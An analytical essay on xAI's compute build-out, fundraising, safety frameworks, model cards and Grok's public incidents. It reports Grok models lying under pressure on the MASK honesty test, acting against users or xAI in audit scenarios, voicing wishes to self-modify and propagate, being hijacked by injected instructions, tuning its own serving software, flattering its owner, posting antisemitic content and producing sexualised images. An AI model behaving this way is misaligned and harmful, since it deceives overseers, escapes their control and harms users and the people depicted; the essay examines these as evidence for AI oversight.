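For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests the company may have wanted faster approval. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that xAI was running turbines there without permits. They believed there were 33, but the state regulator confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. In response to a request for an emergency shutdown, xAI said its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

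The neighbours' complaint is about air pollution, not superintelligence, but the turbines show how much xAI would pay and risk to avoid a delay of months. One would expect this from a company that believes it is in a race. It also makes it harder to believe that xAI would have accepted a much longer delay for safety unless it was sure its rivals had accepted the same one.

### The money

xAI paid for this with other people's money as well as Musk's. It announced that it had raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion in December. On 1 July 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley announced a further $10 billion, half of it debt. In the autumn xAI was negotiating a still larger round, which closed at $20 billion in January 2026. Its capital spending on Colossus was about $6 billion in 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI.

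By mid-2025 xAI had raised $22 billion, about 1,600 times the $14 million that Musk and his foundation had given to the Future of Life Institute. The comparison is a little unfair because a frontier laboratory costs far more than a research grant and investors expect their money back, but that expectation also makes it harder to pause. In 2023 xAI could have stopped at almost no cost. By the end of 2025 it owed interest whether or not it trained anything, its chips were losing value every month, and its shareholders had paid for growth. Musk had made the pause he had asked for in the letter more expensive for himself. The same happened to OpenAI and Anthropic, which raised even larger sums.

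### Faster than the field, then slower

The compute in frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six, according to Epoch AI. From Grok-1 to Grok 3, xAI's training compute grew 160-fold in fifteen and a half months, a rate of about fifty-fold a year. Any company that starts from nothing can grow at a spectacular rate, though, so it is fairer to ask how xAI's models compare with where the trend would have taken GPT-4. If t is the number of years since GPT-4's release, the trend is

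2.1 × 10²⁵ × 5ᵗ FLOP

For Grok 3, t is 1.93 and the result is 4.7 × 10²⁶.

| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Relative to GPT-4 | Relative to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 4 November 2023 | 2.9 × 10²⁴, within a factor of 10 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Grok-2 | 13 August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵, within a factor of 3 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶, within a factor of 3 | 22 | 1.0 |
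| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶, very uncertain | 24 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | no public estimate | unknown | unknown |

xAI began at a twentieth of the trend and reached it in fifteen months. The figure for Grok 3 rests on xAI's statement that it used about 15 times as much compute as Grok-2. Musk had earlier said ten times, according to Tom's Hardware, which would give 3 × 10²⁶ and put Grok 3 at about two thirds of the trend. It would still be the largest training run known at that date.

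Colossus made xAI's growth look faster than it was. Epoch AI also estimates the total computing power available to each laboratory in H100 equivalents, which count each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025.

| Laboratory | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5 times |
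| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7 times |
| Meta | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0 times |
| xAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0 times |

Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million at the end of 2025. These are medians with wide ranges, and Epoch AI's own documentation gives a slightly higher figure for xAI, 635,000. Even so, xAI was about level with Anthropic at the end of 2024 and had about half as much computing power as Anthropic a year later. It was probably last of the five. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, had predicted that Colossus 2 would put xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic in the capacity of a single training cluster by the third quarter of 2025. xAI did specialise in such clusters, while the other laboratories spread their chips over many sites and used a large share of them to serve customers.

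OpenAI and Anthropic added more computing power than xAI in 2025, and would surely have wanted most of it whatever Musk did. This weakens the charge that he pushed the whole field to go faster. He has less of a defence on the size of individual training runs, because he had signed the pause letter and by February 2025 his company xAI had the largest known run in the world.

### Grok 3, Grok 4 and what the compute bought

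An early version of Grok 3 took first place on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a week later, was better at many programming tasks with perhaps a fourteenth of the compute. xAI may have needed so much hardware partly because its methods were behind. If so, the size of Grok 3 overstates how far the company had advanced what AI could do.

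Musk presented Grok 4 on a livestream on 9 July 2025, the day after xAI removed posts in which Grok praised Hitler. For Grok 4, xAI greatly expanded reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million hours of H100 time. It used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly as much energy as 3,800 Americans use in a year, counting all forms of energy. Grok 4's estimated training compute is only slightly above Grok 3's, but the uncertainty in both figures is much larger than the difference between them.

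At the launch, Musk said that Grok 4 was better than almost all graduate students in every subject at once, and that creating an intelligence far greater than one's own was somewhat unnerving. He expected the outcome to be good, but said he would want to be there to see it even if it were bad.

That last remark fits poorly with conditional support for a pause, since a conditional supporter would be relieved to stop. Musk sounded like someone who wanted to watch whatever happened. The remark is weak evidence, because it was an aside at a product launch and people do joke about what frightens them. But he had the whole industry's attention that evening and the largest training run in the world to bargain with, and he did not say on what terms xAI would stop. xAI also released the model without a system card.

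Grok 4 led several difficult tests when it came out. It scored about 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, nearly twice the previous best. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks later, xAI's lead had mostly gone. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect it lacked its competitors' improvements in method.

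xAI used the same reinforcement-learning system to improve the style, personality and reliability of Grok 4.1, which Thompson dates to 17 November 2025. The model went to the top of the same voting website, by then called LMArena, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it the next day.

### Two statements without his name

Musk signed neither of the two best-known statements on AI danger that followed the pause letter. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the first, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Reuters that he had invited Musk and hoped he would sign that week. Six weeks later Hendrycks became an adviser to xAI.

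This absence means very little, because Musk had said much the same thing in public for nine years and the statement asked nobody to stop anything. Since signing it didn't commit anyone to stopping, the signatures of the three laboratory heads are weak evidence that they would have accepted a pause.

The Future of Life Institute published the second statement on 22 October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, along with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had also signed the 2023 letter. Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the statement.

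Musk could have had honest objections. A prohibition with no end date is a much bigger demand than a six-month pause, and he may have doubted that scientists would ever agree or that China would comply. He could also have believed that a truth-seeking superintelligence was humanity's best chance. However, a prohibition would have bound his rivals too, like the pause he had asked for in 2023. He could again have signed just to be on record, and in 2025 he still put the risk of catastrophe at up to one in five. The most obvious change since March 2023, when he had no model to stop training, was that by October 2025 he had Colossus.

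## xAI's written safety rules and how it followed them

By the time Musk had training runs that might warrant a pause, xAI had also published rules for handling dangerous models. Unlike a signature on a letter, such rules can specify in advance which test result would make a company stop, so outsiders can check whether it did. xAI published four main versions between February 2025 and June 2026. The first three did not commit it to stop training a model under any circumstances. The fourth does, but only if xAI itself finds the risks unacceptable, by a standard it has not published.

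### From Seoul to a draft with blanks

xAI first promised such rules in May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.) The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, meaning rules on which risks they would test for and what they would do about them, before the next summit in February 2025. Fortune (2025) adds that they promised to disclose what their models could do and how their risk assessments had turned out. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. Each company would choose its own limits, so the promise was worth only as much as the numbers that followed.

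On 10 February 2025, as the next AI summit opened in Paris, xAI (2025) published an eight-page draft of its safety rules that had "X%" and an example in brackets in place of numerical limits. The example for a test of practical virology was 15%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best language models 35.4%. The draft covered only "future models not currently in development", and xAI said it would release an update within three months.

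The draft's limit on scope mattered more than its blanks because it excluded both of the main models that xAI released in the next six months. Grok 3 came out a week after the draft, and Grok 4 had begun training around September 2024, as xAI (2025) later disclosed.

xAI (2025) reissued the draft on 20 February with the same three-month promise. The final version appeared on 20 August, three months late even if one counts from the reissue. xAI had needed 122 days to build the first stage of Colossus, by Musk's account, and it needed 191 to get from the draft to the final rules. Still, it did better than some of its fellow signatories. By December 2025 only twelve of the twenty had published a framework, and xAI was one of them.

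### The two limits of August 2025

xAI (2025) called the August version its Risk Management Framework and divided the dangers into malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use it concentrated on attacks that could kill more than a hundred people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Loss of control covers AI systems that escape or deceive the people in charge of them. The framework has one numerical limit for each category.

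To limit malicious use, xAI's rules require Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" about biology and chemistry. xAI wrote the queries with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They cover the steps where someone making a weapon is likely to get stuck, such as evading controls on laboratory supplies or growing a virus in animal cells. Filters scan conversations for these topics and block the answers. xAI set no limit for cyberattacks, because outside testers had found Grok less capable than a human professional, and none for nuclear weapons, because governments guard the materials closely.

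The one-in-twenty limit is an average over a list of queries, so it reveals little about how Grok holds up against one determined person, who can keep asking. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, after 20 attempts and 95% after 60. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that catches one wording will probably catch similar ones. xAI can also ban a suspicious user, and the attacker would need answers to many questions.

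xAI's limit for loss of control is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Evaluators record the model's answer in a situation where it would gain by lying, then ask about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what it believes. The model has lied if it holds a consistent belief and its answer under pressure contradicts that belief. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's adviser, helped design the test.

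The dishonesty rate is therefore

P(lie) = b × l

where b is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and l is the share of those on which it lies. A model that has consistent beliefs about 80% of the questions and lies on 54% of them scores 43%. A more confused model, with consistent beliefs about only 60%, would score 32% with the same readiness to lie.

A limit of one half is lenient for a company whose owner thinks honesty is what will make AI safe. xAI had used the same limit as an example in its February draft. Of the five measures proposed for loss of control, xAI kept only this one. The four it dropped would have tested whether Grok would seek power, spread copies of systems like itself, or resist correction.

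In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". An AI could pass a test about small lies while planning to escape, or fail it without having any such plan. This criticism is mostly right, but the test has some relevance because a model that lies readily under pressure is harder to supervise. xAI itself admitted that realistic tests are hard to build and that a model may behave differently if it recognises one.

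### Who decides, and what a failed test leads to

xAI described the two limits as conditions for deployment, so a model that exceeds one should stay unreleased. Near the end of the same document, however, it wrote that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. Its example was a model that could help hackers but would help defenders more. That is a reasonable case, but the exception is not confined to cases like it, and xAI did not promise to tell anyone when it used the exception.

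xAI also did not say who would make the decision. It said it designates "risk owners", employees responsible for particular dangers, but it did not name them or give them the power to block a release. The December 2025 version also made the risk owners responsible for periodic audits, so they check their own work. In practice, Musk or someone he can overrule presumably makes the decision.

xAI weakened its language on emergencies between the draft and the final version. In February it wrote that if a running system made a catastrophe materially more likely, it "would temporarily fully shut down" that system. In August it wrote that it "may" do so. It had also promised to notify the police immediately of an imminent threat, but in the final version it wrote only that it might do so if it thought this was warranted. Lawyers often make such changes to avoid creating obligations, and xAI might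 well act the same way in a real emergency, but it is no longer committed to taking either step.

### Whether xAI has promised to stop

California gave the promises some legal force. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and took effect on 1 January 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, observes that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law.

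xAI updated its rules two days earlier and renamed them the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. It kept both numerical limits and adopted the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100 deaths. It also wrote that it reviews dangers such as "oversight evasion" before using a model widely inside the company. This was a real improvement, because a model can do harm before its release, and the two limits apply only to deployment.

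The next version took effect on 30 June 2026 and appears to be the current one. xAI (2026) took much of the document's terminology from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter it had signed the summer before. The document lists four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Ten months earlier, xAI had thought Grok too weak at hacking to need special limits, but in the June version it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift".

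Unlike the earlier versions, this one also contains a commitment that xAI "will only proceed with the development" of a model, or with its release or use, if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

| Version | Numerical limits | If a running system becomes dangerous | Commitment to stop development |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Examples only | xAI "would" shut it down | None |
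| August 2025 | Two | xAI "may" shut it down | None |
| December 2025 | The same two | xAI "may" shut it down | None |
| June 2026 | None published | xAI "may" shut it down | Yes, if xAI finds the risks unacceptable |

Taken literally, the June commitment goes further than the pause letter. It would require xAI to stop even if other developers did not, which someone who supports a pause only if others join would not have to do. But nobody outside the company can tell when the condition for stopping has been met. xAI mentions "risk tiers" and a margin of safety without giving a figure for either, and says that the final decision reflects an overall judgment. A company that judged every risk acceptable could therefore keep this commitment without ever stopping anything. The specific measures xAI lists include restricting who can use a model, adding controls and reassessing the risks, but not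 halting a training run.

xAI removed the two numerical limits six months after SB 53 made them enforceable. Without them, a prosecutor would find it much harder to show that the company had broken its own rules. xAI may have rewritten the document just to satisfy European regulators, and an overall judgment can be wiser than a single score, particularly when the score is as poor a measure as MASK.

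### Grok 4 without a system card

On 9 July 2025, with the draft two months overdue, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, called such reports an industry standard and contrasted the omission with Musk's warnings about AI. The omission also fell short of xAI's promise in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments.

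Researchers at rival laboratories objected in public, which they seldom do. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". He acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems too, but said they at least tested for dangers and documented what they found. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and said competition was not his reason for speaking. Both men's employers had also been lax, as had Google. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that spring without a system card, and Google had published the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. But neither company had released its most capable model without a report or a date for one.

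Hendrycks replied that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, Marks was wrong about the testing but right about the documentation. This matters for judging xAI's intentions, but it did not help anyone trying to find out in July whether the model was safe.

The results came out on 20 August, 42 days after the release and on the same day as the final framework. They gave cause for concern about the delay. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) named biology as the company's area of highest concern. Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% on the text questions of the virology test, about three times the experts' average, and also beat experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. xAI had added filters against biological and chemical weapons and rated the overall risk as low.

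The filters may have been in place from the first day, but the card does not show this, because xAI tested the versions "now available" in August and gave no date for the filters. For six weeks, the public had access to a model that outscored virologists on some of their own practical problems, with no published evidence about its safeguards. Such a high score is a good reason to publish the safeguards along with the model, although it does not mean that a novice could make a virus with Grok's help, since laboratory work also takes skill and equipment.

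### Two models over the limit

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the new framework, covers a small model that writes software. The model's dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9%, above the framework's limit of 50%. xAI released it anyway, arguing that people would use it for coding and not as a general assistant.

Stein-Perlman pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the limit had no exception for coding models, and wondered why anyone would leave them out when thinking about loss of control. A coding model runs commands and edits files, so it can do more damage than a chatbot that only produces text. xAI may not have broken its rules as written, because it could have relied on its clause about benefits outweighing a benchmark. A week after publishing his criticism, Stein-Perlman wrote that the company had not replied.

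Another model, Grok 4 Fast, exceeded the limit only when it answered without reasoning first. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports a dishonesty rate of 63% in that mode and 47% when the model reasoned first.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK |
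| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67% | "MASK-Rectified" |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 1.9% | "MASK-Rectified" |

Grok 4.1's measured deception rate was 49%, just under the 50% limit. The test had 1,000 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate could easily have been above 50%. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says that the company trained the model to be honest and that this reduced deception. Yet the rate was higher than Grok 4's, and The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that the model also agreed with users' mistakes about three times as often as Grok 4.

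The limit could have been credible evidence of xAI's commitment to safety, but only if the company had held back a model because of it. When Grok Code Fast 1 clearly failed to meet the limit, xAI found a reason to release it anyway. Waiting would have done the company little harm, since the model was a minor product and xAI could have spent a few weeks training it to lie less. This decision is better evidence of how xAI treats its rules than the text of the rules.

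### The cards of 2026

The later cards are more informative. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to test for deception and scheming. xAI also ran an automated audit, in which another program invented realistic situations to tempt the model into bad behaviour. Grok 4.20 helped with misuse in 14% of the chat scenarios, down from 33% for Grok 4.1. It acted against its users in 14% of the scenarios designed to provoke this, such as one where the users planned to flood a village, and against xAI in 4%.

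xAI reported some unwelcome results as well. When a customer's standing instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along with it 32% of the time, twice as often as Grok 4. Asked what it would do if it had no duties or constraints, it expressed a wish to modify itself, increase its intelligence, propagate itself and explore the universe. A chatbot's answer to such a question is weak evidence of what it would do, because it has read a great deal of science fiction. But these are close to the desires that xAI had proposed to measure in February 2025 and then dropped from its rules.

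The Grok 4.20 card lists Grok 4's scores beside the new ones for dishonesty, which had improved, but not for two tests of the misuse of agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. Those earlier scores are only in Grok 4's card, so it is easier to miss that the results got worse. Grok 4 completed 14% of harmful tasks, and Grok 4.20 completed 30%. Attempts to hijack the model with hidden instructions succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4 and 33% against Grok 4.20. xAI had tested Grok 4 with protective instructions switched on and may have tested Grok 4.20 without them, which could explain part of the change.

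According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that the model came without a model card. The card is dated 14 July, six days after the release, compared with an earlier delay of six weeks. But SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release. Unless SpaceXAI had published the required information elsewhere, it was late under the law as well as by its competitors' standards.

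SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its main purpose is to describe what the model can do. It reports a dishonesty rate below 1%, down from 27%. But SpaceXAI had changed the scoring so that an answer no longer counts as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. The change is defensible, since playing a role isn't lying. However, SpaceXAI did not publish the score under the old rules, so readers can't tell how much of the fall came from a more honest model and how much from more lenient scoring.

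In August, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) stated that the model was below the company's framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, but the June framework contains no numerical thresholds of this kind. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, more than four times the 15% that xAI had once given as an example of a limit. The comparison is imperfect because SpaceXAI switched off the safeguards for this test, and the February draft was vague about whether they should be on. In SpaceXAI's own tests, the model refused every dangerous biology and chemistry request. It complied with 6.9% of harmful or borderline hacking requests, compared with 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

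SpaceXAI also described how an earlier version of Grok 4.6 had worked on speeding itself up. In five hours it tried 297 changes to the software that runs it, and engineers deployed three of its proposals. The gains were small, between 1.5% and 3.1%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks track AI that accelerates AI research as a danger, because it could make progress too fast for people to supervise. SpaceXAI's framework has no category for this danger, and the company presented the capability as a selling point.

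### The safety staff

These tests need staff to run them and to argue for a delay when the results are bad. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who had led parts of xAI's work on safety and model behaviour had announced their departures within a few weeks, from a team already small by industry standards. The next month The Verge quoted an unnamed former employee who called safety "a dead org" at xAI. One anonymous remark proves little, and people often leave AI companies. The tests for Grok 4.20 and its successors show that somebody continued the work.

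Musk answered on X that safety was everyone's job at xAI. He said separate safety departments have no power and exist to calm outsiders, and pointed out that Tesla and SpaceX made very safe cars and rockets without one. He had a point, because a safety team that cannot stop a release does little to make it safer. But if safety is everyone's job, it is even more important to know who has the power to stop a release. Tesla and SpaceX also work under different conditions, because regulators test cars and license rocket launches, and engineers can crash a car or lose an unmanned rocket and learn from the wreck. xAI itself had written in its August 2025 framework that advanced AI presents "unique challenges" compared with fields such as aerospace engineering.

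### What outsiders measured

The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, also grades AI companies. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts reads the companies' public documents and questionnaire answers, then grades each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. In *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. It received a failing grade, as did China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. Anthropic came first overall, and OpenAI led in risk assessment.

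The Institute campaigns for a slower pace, so its panel may be stricter with every company than other judges would be. It has no obvious reason to be stricter with Musk, a former donor and adviser. The fall of three places probably exaggerates the change, because companies in the middle of the table had been close together and Meta had improved. The experts judge what companies disclose and promise, and cannot see how dangerous a company's models are or how careful it is in private. The index is therefore good evidence that xAI's public commitments are weak, but only indirect evidence about Grok.

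SpaceXAI has published results from an internal test of whether an agent truthfully reports the work it has done. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 65% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 59%. Because the company ran the test itself, another group would have to repeat it before anyone could rely on the ranking. SpaceXAI also tests how well Grok can do its engineers' jobs, and one task is to diagnose "reward hacking", in which a model in training earns its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the work. The company therefore knows about this kind of cheating, but its June framework sets no limit on it.

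## Grok's answers compared with the promise of truth

Outsiders can verify very little of what xAI says about dangerous models, but anyone with an X account can ask Grok a question and check the answer. As a result, outsiders have tested Musk's promise of a "maximally truth-seeking" AI more than any of his other promises. In 2026 Grok did better than its competitors on some tests of accuracy and worse on others. Its answers on political subjects kept changing, sometimes soon after Musk complained about them.

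### How a developer steers a chatbot

A developer can change what a chatbot says through its training data, through human ratings and through its system prompt.

A model that learns from more posts on X and fewer newspapers will pick up different facts and a different tone. Changing the data is slow and expensive because the developer must retrain the model for the change to take effect. In June 2025 Musk proposed an extreme version of this approach, in which Grok would rewrite the whole body of human knowledge to remove its errors and xAI would train the next model on the result.

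Human ratings work by comparison. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second network to give every answer a score r, chosen so that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, raters should prefer A 73% of the time. The developer uses the scores as rewards in further training, so the chatbot learns to give answers that raters like. If the raters or their written guidelines favour flattery or one side in politics, the chatbot learns that too.

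The system prompt is about a page of instructions, normally hidden from users, that the program places before the user's first message. It doesn't change the model's parameters, and it works only because the model uses all the preceding text to predict the next word. An employee can rewrite it in minutes and change the answers that millions of people get. The effects are hard to predict, because a phrase such as "politically incorrect" also draws on whatever the model has learned about people who describe themselves that way.

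Grok also reads web pages and posts on X before it answers, so strangers can influence it as well.

### Two unauthorised instructions

Less than a week after Grok 3's release, users found a line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, according to Fortune (2025). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI removed the line once users pointed it out, and that Babuschkin called it "obviously not in line with our values".

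His account is plausible because xAI let users read the prompt, and a company that wanted to hide such an instruction would have put it elsewhere. But it means that one person could censor Grok on the owner's behalf without anyone else reviewing the change. The same week, Grok said that Musk and Trump both deserved the death penalty. According to Futurism, xAI dealt with this through the prompt as well, instructing Grok to say that an AI may not make that choice.

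On 14 May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to Gizmodo, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. Many users suspected Musk, who grew up in South Africa and had accused politicians there of promoting a genocide of white people, but his accusations are not evidence that he changed the prompt.

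xAI promised closer monitoring and new checks on who could edit the prompt. It also began to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so that the public could comment on every change, according to IT-Online. That week Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and xAI did not make clear whether the same modification was responsible, The Decoder (2025) noted.

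### July 2025

In June Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. xAI then told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased (Fortune, 2025), and over the 4 July weekend told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) thought that these instructions and the material Grok draws on probably contributed to the false and offensive posts that followed.

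On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic memes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, temporarily took the chatbot offline and changed its prompts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That evening Grok's account posted that the company "is training only truth-seeking", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) records.

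xAI apologised four days later and gave a different cause. It stated that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, according to The Post Millennial. These made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. The update ran for 16 hours. Musk's own explanation was that Grok had been too eager to please.

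xAI also stated that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes. This is true in the sense that the parameters were the same before and after. But a few lines of text were enough to turn a helpful assistant into one that praised Hitler, and how easily that happens depends partly on how the developer has trained the model.

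xAI had released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts, and users soon noticed that it searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as immigration and Israel. AiNews' *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that the developer Jeremy Howard and others reproduced this in fresh conversations. Nothing in the published prompt told Grok to do it. The programmer Simon Willison suggested that the model had inferred it, according to Briefly's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*. xAI agreed. It explained that when someone asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none, remembered that xAI had built it, and looked up what the company or Musk thought. The fix was a new line in the prompt telling Grok to reach its own conclusions.

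The July episode is more worrying for a truth-seeking AI than the February instruction, although it did less harm. An employee had told Grok to protect Musk in February, whereas in July the model's own reasoning led it to answer with its owner's opinions. xAI had not intended this and did not notice it before the release.

Publishing the prompts was the most valuable of xAI's remedies. Anthropic already did so, but many developers don't. It also gave xAI some credibility, since journalists and researchers used the files to embarrass the company. *Don't Change My View* (2025), one of the papers that used them, reproduces Grok 4's prompt, which told it to pursue "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" even when a user demanded a partisan answer. But a published prompt doesn't show the training data or ratings. The files did not reveal the old instructions that came back on 7 July or Grok's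 habit of consulting Musk, and the public has only xAI's word that the file on GitHub is the one in use.

### Praise for Musk and sexualised images

In November 2025, days after the release of Grok 4.1, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and could beat Mike Tyson in a fight. Many of the replies soon disappeared. Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying absurdly positive things about him, and insulted himself to make the point. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) cites Grok's praise as one reason to doubt that Musk is fit to develop AI.

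Musk's explanation is partly right. Once the first replies had spread, people competed to get the silliest reply, and some of their questions had no sensible answer. But his explanation does not account for Grok choosing Musk in simple comparisons with professional athletes. A model that has learned to please, and that presents its owner's views as its own, could easily favor him without anyone ordering it.

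In late December, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok did so and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group examined a sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million, so the estimate for children is based on only about a hundred images, but even with a large error the total would still be in the thousands.

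Grok's account posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards". Musk put the responsibility on users, saying they would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded illegal material. On 9 January 2026 xAI restricted image-making on X to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but did not stop the practice. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

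The images are evidence about safeguards and have little to do with truthfulness, since nobody who asked for one thought it was real. Other companies had blocked such requests for years. xAI took about two weeks to do so, and in that time the pictures appeared on a website that Musk owned and used every day.

### How accurate Grok is

Early results were poor. In a test by the Columbia Journalism Review, researchers asked Grok 3 to identify the sources of quotations from 200 news articles. It named the right article 21% of the time, gave a completely correct answer five times and never declined to answer. Many of its links were broken or invented.

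Grok 4 did far better a year later. On 14 days in February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and James Zou asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories, in six languages. They report in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) that Grok 4 got 95.0% right. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6%, a lead of about 13 questions in 2,100, which could be chance.

They also slipped a false detail into about 100 questions. Grok 4 still found the correct answer 70% of the time, the best result of the four models tested this way, compared with 19% for GPT-5. Grok detected only 59% of the false details, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but its searches often found the right facts anyway.

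The test suited Grok in one respect, because its questions came from BBC stories. More than a quarter of Grok's answers cited the BBC, while GPT-5 and Claude almost never did. The BBC forbids AI companies to copy its pages without permission, so a chatbot whose maker obeys will do worse on these questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the paper behind the Stanford article, explains that the BBC's pages are also unusually easy to find, so every chatbot would probably do worse on questions from other outlets' stories.

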